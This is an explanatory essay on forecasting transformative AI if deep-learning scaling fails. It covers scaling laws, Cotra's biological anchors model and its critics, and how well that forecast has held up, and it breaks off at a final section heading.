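# Forecasting transformative AI this century if deep learning does not scale

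## The question and what it would mean for scaling to fail

Transformative artificial intelligence (TAI) is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016) set out the idea in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was deciding how much attention to give the risks of AI. Under his more concrete tests, an AI would count if it could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing the technology behind such a revolution. It would also count if it could do the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of world wages, at roughly the cost of employing people. Surveillance tools or autonomous weapons would count too if they became the main driver of a change that large. In a 2021 interview with the podcast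 host Daniel Filan, Karnofsky's colleague Ajeya Cotra described TAI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

This definition concerns effects, which separates TAI from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. A system that was superb at designing experiments but poor at most other things could be transformative without being general. An AGI can also fail to be transformative, at least for a while, if factories and hospitals take decades to reorganise around it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, that American manufacturing took two to four decades to show productivity gains from electricity.

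Forecasters usually give a timeline, a probability distribution over the date when TAI or AGI arrives. Most timelines that put TAI within a few decades assume that deep learning, the method behind current AI, will keep improving as companies scale it, which means giving it more computing power, data and money while keeping broadly the same methods. The question is how much of such a forecast still holds if scaling fails. Scaling has not failed as of December 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the testing organisation METR, reports fast progress, though Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, describes a Stanford study according to which scaling is running into limits. If scaling failed now, we would be left with far more capable systems than if it had failed in 2020.

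### Deep learning and scaling

A neural network passes data through layers of simple calculating units, loosely modelled on neurons. The "deep" in deep learning refers to these layers. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. To train the network, developers show it examples and adjust the weights when its output is wrong. After enough examples, a network can learn to recognise faces without anyone writing rules for it, with the early layers responding to edges and the later ones to whole faces. Most leading models use a layout called the transformer, which has a mechanism for picking out the parts of the input that matter most.

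Compute is the computing power used to train, test or run AI, counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and training compute for the biggest models has grown about fivefold a year. Training data has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same result with less compute, is estimated at two- to sixfold a year. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the gain from better methods since some base year, and on these figures it grows ten- to thirtyfold a year. The range is wide because algorithmic progress is hard to measure.

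The line between scaling and a new method is partly a convention. For most of the past decade, the gains came from bigger training runs. More recently, they have come increasingly from further training after the main run and from letting a model reason at length before it answers. These reasoning systems are still neural networks that do better with more compute, so they count as scaling. A new paradigm would be a larger break, as different from today's methods as deep learning or the transformer was from what came before. Someone who defined scaling as increasing model size alone could argue that it has already failed once and was replaced almost immediately.

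Forecasters like scaling because it has been regular. A scaling law is a fitted formula that links a model's error or performance to its size, data and compute. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) gives a recent version, which extends an earlier formula known as Chinchilla:

$$L = E + (L_0 - E)\,\frac{h}{1+h} \quad\text{where}\quad h = a/N^{\alpha} + b/T^{\beta} + cN^{\gamma}/D^{\delta}$$

Here $L$ is the model's error, $N$ its number of adjustable weights, $T$ the number of training examples counting repeats, and $D$ the number of different examples. $L_0$ is the error of a model that has learned nothing, and $E$ is the error that no amount of scaling can remove. The remaining letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. A larger model shrinks $a/N^{\alpha}$, and longer training shrinks $b/T^{\beta}$. The last term, $cN^{\gamma}/D^{\delta}$, is the penalty for overfitting, which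 roughly means memorising the examples instead of learning from them. It grows with the size of the model and shrinks as the number of different examples increases.

Under such a law, each successive gain takes more resources than the last, right from the start. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, to pick a value for illustration, halving $a/N^{\alpha}$ takes about ten times as many weights, and halving it again takes ten times more. Steady progress along this curve therefore requires exponential growth in the inputs. Scaling has always had diminishing returns in this sense, so a failure of scaling has to mean something worse.

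### Three kinds of failure

Scaling could fail because its inputs run short. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the compute cost of a leading training run at about $500 million, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the stock of high-quality public human writing between 2026 and 2032. Chips and electricity could also become scarce, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says present growth is technically feasible until around 2030.

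*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much slower compute growth would delay AI progress. It measures progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. The paper ties growth in the time horizon to growth in compute and uses OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under these assumptions, AI can complete tasks that take a person a month, at 50% success, in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. The calculation starts from the 2019 to 2025 trend, so the delays deserve more attention than the dates.

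It also assumes that better algorithms come from running more experiments, so a compute shortage slows algorithmic progress too. The delay would shrink if AI systems doing research could make up for the missing chips. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) looked at evidence that AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, and concluded that this rules out the strongest claims about compute as a bottleneck, but that compute could still become one a bit later. Either way, a shortage mostly delays progress, which picks up again as chips get cheaper and companies build power stations.

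Returns can flatten even if the chips and the data arrive. Models might stop improving at the rate the scaling law predicts, or the error might keep falling without making them more useful. The closest historical parallel is the speed of airliners, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, makes this comparison in its scenario for stalled progress. In that scenario, the AI of 2030 quickly does many tasks that take people hours, but it still makes things up, needs detailed prompting and review, and has no robust way to learn new skills. The paper compares a milder slowdown to antibiotics, where discoveries came fast from the 1940s to the 1960s and then thinned out as chemists exhausted the easy finds. A plateau lasts until somebody finds a better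 method, which can take a long time, and the one in airliner speed has lasted sixty years so far.

In practice a shortage and a flattening can be hard to tell apart. Hold the number of different examples $D$ fixed in the scaling law, and the overfitting penalty grows with the model while the benefit of size shrinks. Setting the derivative of $h$ to zero gives a best model size,

$$N^{*} = \left(\frac{\alpha a\, D^{\delta}}{\gamma c}\right)^{1/(\alpha+\gamma)}$$

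and beyond it a bigger model does worse. Somebody who watched only the compute would see returns flatten, when the actual trouble was a lack of data. Whitfill and colleagues ran into a small case of this. They plotted time horizon against training compute for two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and the line bent at the top. Llama models of every size had trained on the same body of text, and once the researchers corrected for such imbalances the fit improved (the share of variation it explained rose from 0.906 to 0.949). Money links the two failures in the other direction. If the returns disappoint, companies may cut their spending sharply, and then the inputs run short as well.

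The remaining possibility is that some needed ability never appears at any affordable scale. A scaling law describes average error, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that this average can improve smoothly while a model still fails badly on rare cases. For example, an AI might write excellent code and pass every examination but be unable to learn a job by doing it for a month. Its scaling curves would all look healthy, yet it could not replace a research team. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such gaps. It argues that some tasks are unlearnable because of how the information in them is structured, and that larger models only overfit faster on them.

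The problem with this argument is that a missing ability looks the same as one that nobody has yet learned to elicit. General-purpose models improved abruptly at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, rather than gradually as they grew. So a gap that looks fundamental may need only a simple trick, or it may need a new paradigm, and closing it could take anywhere from months to many decades. A stronger version of the worry is that current systems also can't invent their replacements, so people would have to do that work.

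Sarma and colleagues attach rough dates to these views. The view that scaling needs some targeted help tends to imply AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and the view that deep learning has fundamental limits tends to imply the 2050s or later. These camps are idealised, and the dates don't come from a survey. Even the later range leaves up to half a century for AGI to arrive before 2100.

### Splitting the forecast

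The forecast separates into a part that relies on scaling and a part that does not:

$$P(\text{TAI by 2100}) = P(\text{scaling suffices}) \times P(\text{TAI by 2100} \mid \text{it suffices})$$
$$\qquad\qquad +\; P(\text{scaling fails}) \times P(\text{TAI by 2100} \mid \text{it fails})$$

Scaling fails here if a shortage, a flattening or a missing ability gets in the way before TAI arrives. Otherwise it suffices, so the probabilities of failing and sufficing add up to one. A shortage that only delays TAI from the 2030s to the 2040s counts as a failure, even though TAI still has a very good chance of arriving afterwards. Even if scaling suffices, TAI is not certain, because a war, a ban or slow adoption could hold it back.

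Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of TAI by 2100 is 95% if scaling suffices. One forecaster thinks scaling has a 10% chance of failing, and another thinks 80%. Neither is sure whether the chance of TAI by 2100 would be nearer 20% or 60% if scaling fails.

| Chance that scaling fails | TAI by 2100, if the chance after failure is 20% | TAI by 2100, if the chance after failure is 60% | Difference |
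|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.5% | 91.5% | 4 points |
| 80% | 35% | 67% | 32 points |

Changing the estimated chance of TAI after scaling fails moves the overall forecast by that change times the chance of failure. A forecaster who trusts scaling can therefore make a rough guess at the chance of TAI after failure, but for one who doubts scaling, that guess determines most of the forecast.

Cotra told Filan in 2021 that people's timelines tended to fall into two clusters. Some people expected AI as powerful as a brain any day now, while others thought deep learning could not get there and so put it perhaps 70 years away. She thought both groups were too confident. The sceptics she described were claiming both that scaling would fail and that little would happen for a long time afterwards, and the second claim needs its own argument.

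That argument would have to adjust any forecast it takes from before deep learning. Learning that scaling had failed would lower the chance of TAI, because it would be evidence that the problem is harder than it looked. But the chip factories, large research workforce and capabilities of existing systems left over from the scaling effort would raise it. The chance of TAI after failure also depends on how scaling fails, so it is an average over shortages, flattening and missing abilities, weighted by how likely each is. The lag between an ability and its economic effects matters too. A lag of two to four decades, like electricity's, hardly affects a forecast for 2100 if the AI exists by 2035. If failure delays the AI until 2075, the lag could determine whether those effects arrive by 2100.

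### How one well-known forecast fitted together

In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky put the chance of TAI at more than 10% by 2036, about half by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He reached those numbers by comparing several approaches in a table, many of them from Open Philanthropy reports. The table below follows his rows and adds a column on deep learning.

| Approach | What it gave in 2021 | Does it rest on deep learning? |
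|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | About 20% by 2036, 50% by 2060, 70% by 2100 | In part: the answers mix both branches of the split |
| Biological anchors | More than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055, about 80% by 2100 | Yes |
| Whether this century is unusual | Many reasons to think so before considering AI | No |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060, 20% by 2100 | Not on the method, though the deep-learning boom swells the inputs it counts |
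| Economic history and growth theory | Past growth, projected forward, gives explosive growth (above 30% a year) by 2043–2065 | No |
| Record of past AI forecasts | Hype peaked in 1956–1973, and later accounts often exaggerate it | No |

Only the survey and the biological anchors model appeared under the heading of probability estimates. The survey was limited because it asked about human-level machine intelligence, not TAI, and because differently worded questions produced much later dates. The other rows dealt with the burden of proof, meaning whether TAI this century is so outlandish that believing in it would take extraordinary evidence. These rows included the semi-informative priors, even though they yield percentages, based on how long people have tried to build TAI and how much they have put in. Karnofsky's email in Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative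 AI* (2022) makes the same division.

Karnofsky gave no formula for combining the rows, but biological anchors fairly clearly counted most. They estimate when someone could afford to train a neural network on the scale of the human brain. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he called them the most informative forecast he had and said that his own best guesses were similar. His two-thirds probability of transformative AI by 2100 is a little below both the survey and the anchors, which fits his stated preference for erring on the conservative side. He also named the model's central assumption, that computing power is the bottleneck.

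Without the anchors, the table has one set of probabilities that does not depend on how AI works, and it gives 20% by 2100. Karnofsky would not have given that figure for a world in which scaling fails, because he had a separate reply to that objection. He argued that the forecast would be too early only if AI needed breakthroughs that researchers could not achieve over several decades, even with plenty of money, talent and processing power and a sustained effort to fix whatever weakness was holding AI back.

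This argument is reasonable if a single ability is missing and the industry is otherwise doing well. It is weaker if returns flatten, because it depends on investors staying and they would then have a reason to leave.

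## Models that estimate how much computing power is needed

The biological anchors model, which Karnofsky gave the most weight in his forecast, began as Ajeya Cotra's draft report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). Cotra asked when somebody could afford to train a single AI model that would transform the world if people ran many copies of it. TAI could also come from many specialised systems, or from a method that nobody has thought of yet. Cotra chose the single large training run because it resembles what AI companies already do, and because compute is easier to measure than ideas.

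The model first estimates how much compute it would have taken to train TAI with 2020 methods. It then projects, for each later year, how much compute a developer could afford and how much the requirement will have fallen as methods improve. The probability of TAI by a given year is then the probability that a developer can afford the required compute by that year.

### From a brain to a training run

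The starting figure comes from the human brain, the only machine known to do this kind of work. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's, estimated that a computer would need roughly 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second to match it. Cotra explained the reasoning in her interview with Filan. The brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the connections between neurons. Each fires about once a second, and each firing amounts to perhaps one to ten FLOP. Neurons may also do computation internally, but there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so each neuron would have to do about a thousand times as much computation as a synapse to change the total much. Some people find this reasoning far too simple for such a mysterious organ, and the estimate could easily be off by a factor of 100 or so.

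Cotra's central guess was that a transformative model would need ten times as much computing power as the brain, or 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much material as a person does in one second. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives the example of reading. People read three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. The factor of ten combines two adjustments. Cotra raised the estimate about a hundredfold because human inventions tend to be worse than their natural counterparts, as cameras are worse than eyes, and lowered it tenfold because a transformative model could do without some human abilities.

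That is the cost of running the model. Training it costs far more, and Cotra estimated the total as

$$\text{training compute} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

where $F$ is the compute per subjective second, $H$ is the number of subjective seconds in one sample of experience, and $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of samples. The number of samples grows with $P$, the number of parameters, which are the network's adjustable weights. Cotra got $P$ from the ratio of compute to parameters in existing networks, which came to about $3 \times 10^{14}$, slightly fewer than the synapses in a brain.

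Her median for $\alpha$ was 0.8, based mostly on experiments with language models. At that value, a network with ten times as many parameters needs $10^{0.8}$, or about 6.3, times as many samples. Each sample also takes ten times as much compute, so the training run takes about 63 times as much. An error in the estimated size of the brain therefore leads to a considerably larger error in the estimated training compute.

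The biggest uncertainty was $H$, which Cotra called the effective horizon length. It is roughly how long the model has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, while one that plays the video game StarCraft may get it only when the game ends, ten minutes later. In natural selection, the feedback is whether an animal reproduces, which takes years. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible for a transformative task.

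To see the formula at work, take $10^{13}$ samples and a horizon of $3 \times 10^4$ seconds, which is about eight hours. The training run then needs

$$10^{16} \times (3 \times 10^{4}) \times 10^{13} = 3 \times 10^{33}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Cotra's own median for horizons of similar length was about ten times higher, probably because she multiplied whole probability distributions, while this example multiplies single values. For comparison, one of the largest training runs before 2020, for the StarCraft program AlphaStar, used about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

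### Six guesses at the requirement

Cotra wasn't sure that a brain-sized network was the right comparison, so she set up six hypotheses about how much compute it would take to train transformative AI. She weighted each by her probability that it describes the smallest amount that would have been enough in 2020.

| Hypothesis | What it takes as its guide | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
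| Lifetime | The computing a brain does while a child grows up | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | A brain-scale network with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10<sup>31</sup> | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and feedback after years | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | A brain-scale network with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
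| Long-horizon network | A brain-scale network with feedback after months or years | 10<sup>38</sup> | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computing in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | No estimate | 10% |

If the lifetime hypothesis were true, training a transformative model would cost so little that a rich company could nearly have tried it already. Cotra took this as evidence against the hypothesis, since AlphaStar cost only about $1 million and somebody would surely have spent more if TAI were within reach. She set the probability that 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would be enough to zero, and reduced the probabilities for larger amounts, up to 10<sup>27</sup>, by progressively less. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one. People who expected TAI within about five years told her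 that she trusted markets too much. She also doubted the hypothesis because machine-learning models consistently need many more examples than people do to learn a comparable skill.

At the other end, the evolution figure multiplies the computation done by all our ancestors alive at a given time, about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP per second, by the 1.2 billion years since the first neurons. Cotra regarded the long-horizon network as the naive default. It assumes that each attempt at a transformative task takes months or years and that there is no shortcut to learning it. She thought there was about an 80% chance that the compute this network requires, or less, would be enough, but could see how somebody would say one third. That person would have to assign the other two thirds to the evolution hypothesis or to nothing in the table working.

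Cotra told Filan that the weights were the most subjective part of the exercise. Giving every hypothesis the same weight barely moved the median date but changed the odds for the next five or ten years a lot.

### When somebody could pay for it

To estimate how much compute would be affordable, Cotra assumed that its price would halve every two and a half years and level off after falling by about six orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest training run would start at $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three and a half years. She capped the total reduction from algorithms at between two and five orders of magnitude, with the highest caps for the hypotheses that required the most compute.

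Epoch AI reports that this gives about an 8% chance of TAI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The last number is high because nearly every requirement in the table eventually becomes affordable. Once hardware reaches its ceiling, a trillion dollars would buy about 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP. By then, algorithmic progress would have cut the long-horizon requirement from 10<sup>38</sup> to about 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP, well within that budget. It would also have cut the evolution requirement from 10<sup>41</sup> to about 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP, which the budget would have a roughly even chance of covering.

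### What the model gives if every hypothesis is too low

All of this depends on one of the six hypotheses being right. Cotra gave about a 10% chance that the computing power needed was greater than any of them allowed. She thought 25% would be defensible but couldn't see how anyone would defend 50% or more, though she said she might be missing some arguments.

Cotra mainly argued that machine learning was already far more efficient than evolution. AlphaStar used less compute than our ancestors' nervous systems used in one second, so if AI had to repeat evolution's work, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as a tiny jellyfish. Evolution was also wasteful, because population sizes depended on how many animals a habitat could feed and reproduction often depended on luck, whereas researchers can design cleaner tests. Since the evolution hypothesis allows for a training run almost twenty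 orders of magnitude larger than anyone could reasonably afford in 2020, Cotra doubted that even experts could be confident it would fail.

I don't think the comparison with AlphaStar settles much. It shows that evolution was an inefficient way to get good vision and motor control, but the worry about scaling is that this kind of training may be unable to find some other ability at all. *Biological anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* makes the point more precisely. To treat evolution as an upper limit on the compute needed, researchers would need a space of possible designs that contains a general intelligence and that they can search efficiently, and nobody knows how to specify one. Evolution had such a space in DNA and living bodies, but the compute estimate doesn't provide researchers with one.

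Cotra could not estimate how much computing power TAI would need in this remaining 10%. Her chart shows this 10% as a hump in an arbitrary place, which plays no part in the calculation. For the timeline, she assumed that TAI would then not arrive in the rest of this century, which she called a somewhat conservative assumption. The zero chance of TAI by 2100 if every hypothesis fails is therefore an assumption rather than a finding.

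The fourth part of the report distinguishes steady algorithmic progress from breakthroughs, which make an impossible or astronomically expensive problem feasible. To represent breakthroughs in her spreadsheet, Cotra lowered the probability that no hypothesis works from 10% in 2020 to 3% in 2100, and divided the difference among the six hypotheses in proportion to their weights. The zero therefore applies only until a breakthrough happens.

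This affects what the model gives in the other branch. Dividing 80% by 90% suggests an 89% chance of TAI by 2100 if some hypothesis holds, but that ignores the breakthroughs. Call the chance that the compute becomes affordable by 2100, if some hypothesis holds, $q$. By 2100 the hypotheses have 97% of the weight between them, so

$$0.97\,q = 0.78, \qquad q \approx 0.80.$$

If the probability of failure were fixed at 10%, the forecast for 2100 would be $0.90 \times 0.80$, or 72%. Cotra tried this in the spreadsheet during the interview and got about 70%.

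The same numbers imply a chance of TAI after failure. Seven of the original ten percentage points move back to the six hypotheses by 2100, and about 80% of those cases then lead to TAI:

$$P(\text{TAI by 2100} \mid \text{no hypothesis holds in 2020}) \approx 0.7 \times 0.80 = 56\%.$$

Cotra's report therefore supports an estimate of either 0% or 56%, depending on whether breakthroughs are allowed for. The 56% rests on her judgement that breakthroughs would overcome the failure in seven cases out of ten, so it is hardly better evidence than the 0%. The table applies both figures to other starting probabilities of failure.

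| Chance that no hypothesis holds in 2020 | TAI by 2100 without breakthroughs | TAI by 2100 if breakthroughs rescue 70% of these cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 78% |
| 25% | 60% | 74% |
| 50% | 40% | 68% |
| 90% | 8% | 58% |

Cotra told Filan that if someone gives only a 10% chance that any of the hypotheses works, the model will give them at most a 10% chance of TAI this century. This limit holds if the breakthroughs are left out. Such a person would probably reject the 70% as well, but would then need another number, which can't be derived from facts about brains or chip prices.

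The 10% concerns the methods of 2020 and what researchers could have added to them within a few years. Deep learning could still succeed later with better architectures or ways of training, so the 10% also isn't the probability that deep learning fails. In addition, Cotra counted a hypothesis as correct if any training run succeeded with about the right amount of compute, whatever the method. For example, a program with no neural network would confirm the medium-horizon hypothesis if it took 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP to train.

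Conversely, scaling can fail even if one of the hypotheses is right, because the compute may cost too much. The model leaves a 22% chance of no TAI by 2100. Only about 3 points of that come from every hypothesis being too low, and the other 19 come from compute remaining unaffordable. The model leaves out the possibility of a data shortage, since Cotra's 10% assumed that developers would have the data and training environments they needed. Karnofsky listed this among the ways the model could be too optimistic, because it might be prohibitively hard to give an AI enough tries at a task like scientific research.

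### How the forecast has held up

*What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, compares Cotra's assumed growth rates with a report card that John Crox compiled in 2025 from Epoch AI's data. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew about 10.7-fold a year, because raw compute grew 3.6-fold (coincidentally the same number) and algorithms became three times as efficient. Over five years, effective compute would grow about 600-fold at the expected rate and about 140,000-fold at the actual rate.

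Cotra forecast spending and chip prices well, but she left out the trend towards longer training runs. Her biggest error was in algorithmic progress, which she expected to be about 30% a year when it was about 200%. On a logarithmic scale, this error accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap between her forecast and the actual outcome.

Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The amount fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for TAI, because researchers can't directly optimise the compute needed to train something that nobody has trained yet. But even a halving every 16 months is an efficiency gain of only about 68% a year, so most of the error came from the benchmark.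 Matching AlexNet was an easy task, and according to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that measured algorithmic progress varies by an order of magnitude between easy tasks, where researchers have already found the main savings, and hard ones.

When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into a later version of the model, he got 2030 as the date for AGI. A rough calculation gives almost the same date. The medium-horizon requirement of $3 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP is about 11.5 orders of magnitude above the 2020 level of 10<sup>23</sup>. At 10.7-fold growth a year, effective compute grows by slightly more than one order of magnitude annually, so it would reach that requirement in 2031 if growth doesn't slow first.

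A forecast with such wide uncertainty should arguably have given more weight to dates this early. Cotra's estimate of the requirement spanned about 22 orders of magnitude, but she gave spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress a single value for each year. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised the model as overconfident for this reason. Because of these single values, a user can enter a slower trend, but the model can't include a probability that investors leave in 2030 or that chips stop getting cheaper sooner than expected.

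The corrected date applies only if scaling works. The look back provides much less evidence about whether it will, because effective compute hasn't yet reached most of the amounts in the table. The largest training runs use 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency that triples each year for six years multiplies this by about 700, to nearly 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in 2020 terms. This is above the median for the lifetime hypothesis but still about a hundred times below the median for the short-horizon network.

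So the absence of TAI in 2026 is weak evidence that all the hypotheses underestimate the compute needed. The evidence would be stronger if effective compute went well past 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP and TAI still hadn't arrived. That would rule out the four hypotheses that require the least compute, which have 65% of the weight, and the chance that all the hypotheses in the table are too low would rise from 10% to 10/35, or 29%. Ruling out the long-horizon network as well would raise it to 50%. These figures are rough because the real hypotheses overlap. At recent growth rates, effective compute would pass 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP in the early 2030s, or later if compute growth slows.

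Astral Codex Ten argues that the short-horizon hypothesis, on which a horizon of seconds is enough for transformative AI, can already be ruled out, because AI systems can do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, yet have not become transformative. This argument seems to confuse two kinds of horizon. Cotra's effective horizon is how long a model acts in training before it gets useful feedback, while METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks the model can do after training. A model that learns mainly from quick feedback and then completes tasks lasting hours is, if anything, evidence for the short-horizon hypothesis. Cotra told Filan in 2021 that this sort of result, where a long task takes little compute to learn, would change her weights the most.

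### Would another method arrive first?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI and the best-known critic of Cotra's model, expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, but for reasons other than confidence in scaling. In his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argued that the quantities in Cotra's formula describe one way of building AI, and that the first AGI might work so differently that they wouldn't apply to it. Similarly, people learned to build aeroplanes between 1900 and 1920, a change that a steady rate of progress in engines would not have predicted. He also suspected that a GPT-type language model would level off not far beyond GPT-3, even if it were the size of a brain.

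Yudkowsky doubted scaling but still had a short timeline. He reasoned that if the known path took until the 2050s, researchers would have thirty years to look for a better one and would probably find one. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) notes that he offered few numbers, apart from a not entirely serious bet with the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds on 2030.

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 post gives him credit for this, because either deep learning would pay off quickly or somebody would invent a replacement, and Cotra's date was too late in both cases. That is fair as far as the date goes. However, he doubted that deep learning would pay off quickly, and so far it has, while no new paradigm of the kind he described has appeared. If scaling failed, his claim that researchers would find a new paradigm in time would matter, but it remains untested. Turning it into a forecast would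 require knowing how often such discoveries happen.

Karnofsky answered that the model sets a rough upper limit on how long TAI should take. If developers find a method that needs less computing power, TAI will come earlier than the model suggests, which is consistent with an upper limit. He thought this fairly likely, since they might combine training with ordinary programming or train systems to learn more efficiently. Cotra likewise expected the model to underestimate the chance of TAI more than fifty years out, because by then the field would probably have found other ways to build it.

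The limit holds only if some amount of training, however expensive, would work. If no amount would produce the missing ability, we can't predict when TAI will arrive from our ability to afford an enormous training run. Karnofsky argued that this was unlikely. He doubted that there was a deep difference between recognising patterns and truly understanding, given how often people's understanding fails in unfamiliar situations, and he was unimpressed by the critics' record of predicting what would be hard for AI. These are reasons to put a low probability on failure, but they don't address what would happen if the method did fail.

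The blogger Nostalgebraist made a different objection, that the whole report was just an elaboration of Moore's law, the trend towards cheaper and denser chips. If compute keeps getting cheaper for long enough, somebody can eventually afford almost any computation, even a rerun of evolution. Astral Codex Ten replied that every forecast has background assumptions, such as no meteor hitting the Earth, and that the model is still useful because it turns them into dates.

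For a forecast of this century, Nostalgebraist's point is stronger than that reply suggests. At the price Cotra gives for AlphaStar, a trillion dollars buys about 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. If chips never got cheaper but algorithms improved as she assumed, the lifetime requirement would fall to about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by 2100, which would be easily affordable. The short-horizon network, at about $3 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, would be borderline, and the median requirement for everything else would be out of reach. The lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses together have only 25% of the weight. By contrast, when Cotra turned off algorithmic progress in the spreadsheet but kept the hardware trend, the chance of TAI by 2100 fell only to about 60%.

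Over the first few years, though, algorithms mattered more than Nostalgebraist's main argument suggested. He had mentioned in passing that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image classifiers, and this turned out to be the weak point. Whether Moore's law continues after 2050 hardly matters if effective compute reaches the required level in the early 2030s, but chip prices become important again if scaling stalls and compute falls short of that level.

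### Later models

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model builds directly on biological anchors. It adds a feedback loop in which AI helps with the research that produces better AI, which moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. Crox put the updated figures into this version. The loop makes effective compute grow faster, but the user still has to specify how much of it AGI needs, so the model relies on Cotra's assumption that some attainable amount is enough.

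The AI Futures Model, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses the time horizon instead of a comparison with the brain, so it doesn't require guessing how many FLOP evolution or a childhood took. Astral Codex Ten reports the team's guess that AI would start to seriously speed up its own development at a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months. The model assumes that the time horizon will keep lengthening as effective compute grows, so it depends on scaling as much as Cotra's did.

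## Measurements of whether scaling is still working

Researchers check whether scaling still works by training models of many sizes in controlled experiments and measuring how well each one predicts text. These experiments isolate the effect of scale, but predicting text is of little use in itself. Researchers also track what the best released models can do, which shows useful abilities but doesn't separate the effect of scale from that of developers' other improvements.

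### What a scaling-law experiment measures

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes and found that their error fell as a power of model size, data and compute. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained over 400 models and fitted the Chinchilla formula:

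$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

As before, $N$ is the number of weights and $E$ is the floor that scaling cannot lower, but $D$ is now the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The error $L$ is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. The formula implied that companies had been building models too large for their data. The team confirmed this with Chinchilla, which did better than an earlier model that used the same compute but had four times as many weights.

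Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives an error of 1.94. Making both ten times larger takes a hundred times as much compute and lowers the error to 1.81. The typical probability the model gives the right token rises from about 14% to about 16%. Nobody could tell from these numbers whether the larger model could write a working program.

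Small reductions in error can matter a lot. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of its attempts, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish 90%. But the error could fall because the model has learned more names and dates, which would not help with a task that depends on planning. The formula also describes only pretraining, the initial training on text, so it leaves out the later training behind much of the recent progress.

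Companies now publish few of these curves for their largest models. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed METR internal figures on pretraining and other kinds of training, but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to judge mainly by what the models can do.

### What the best models can do

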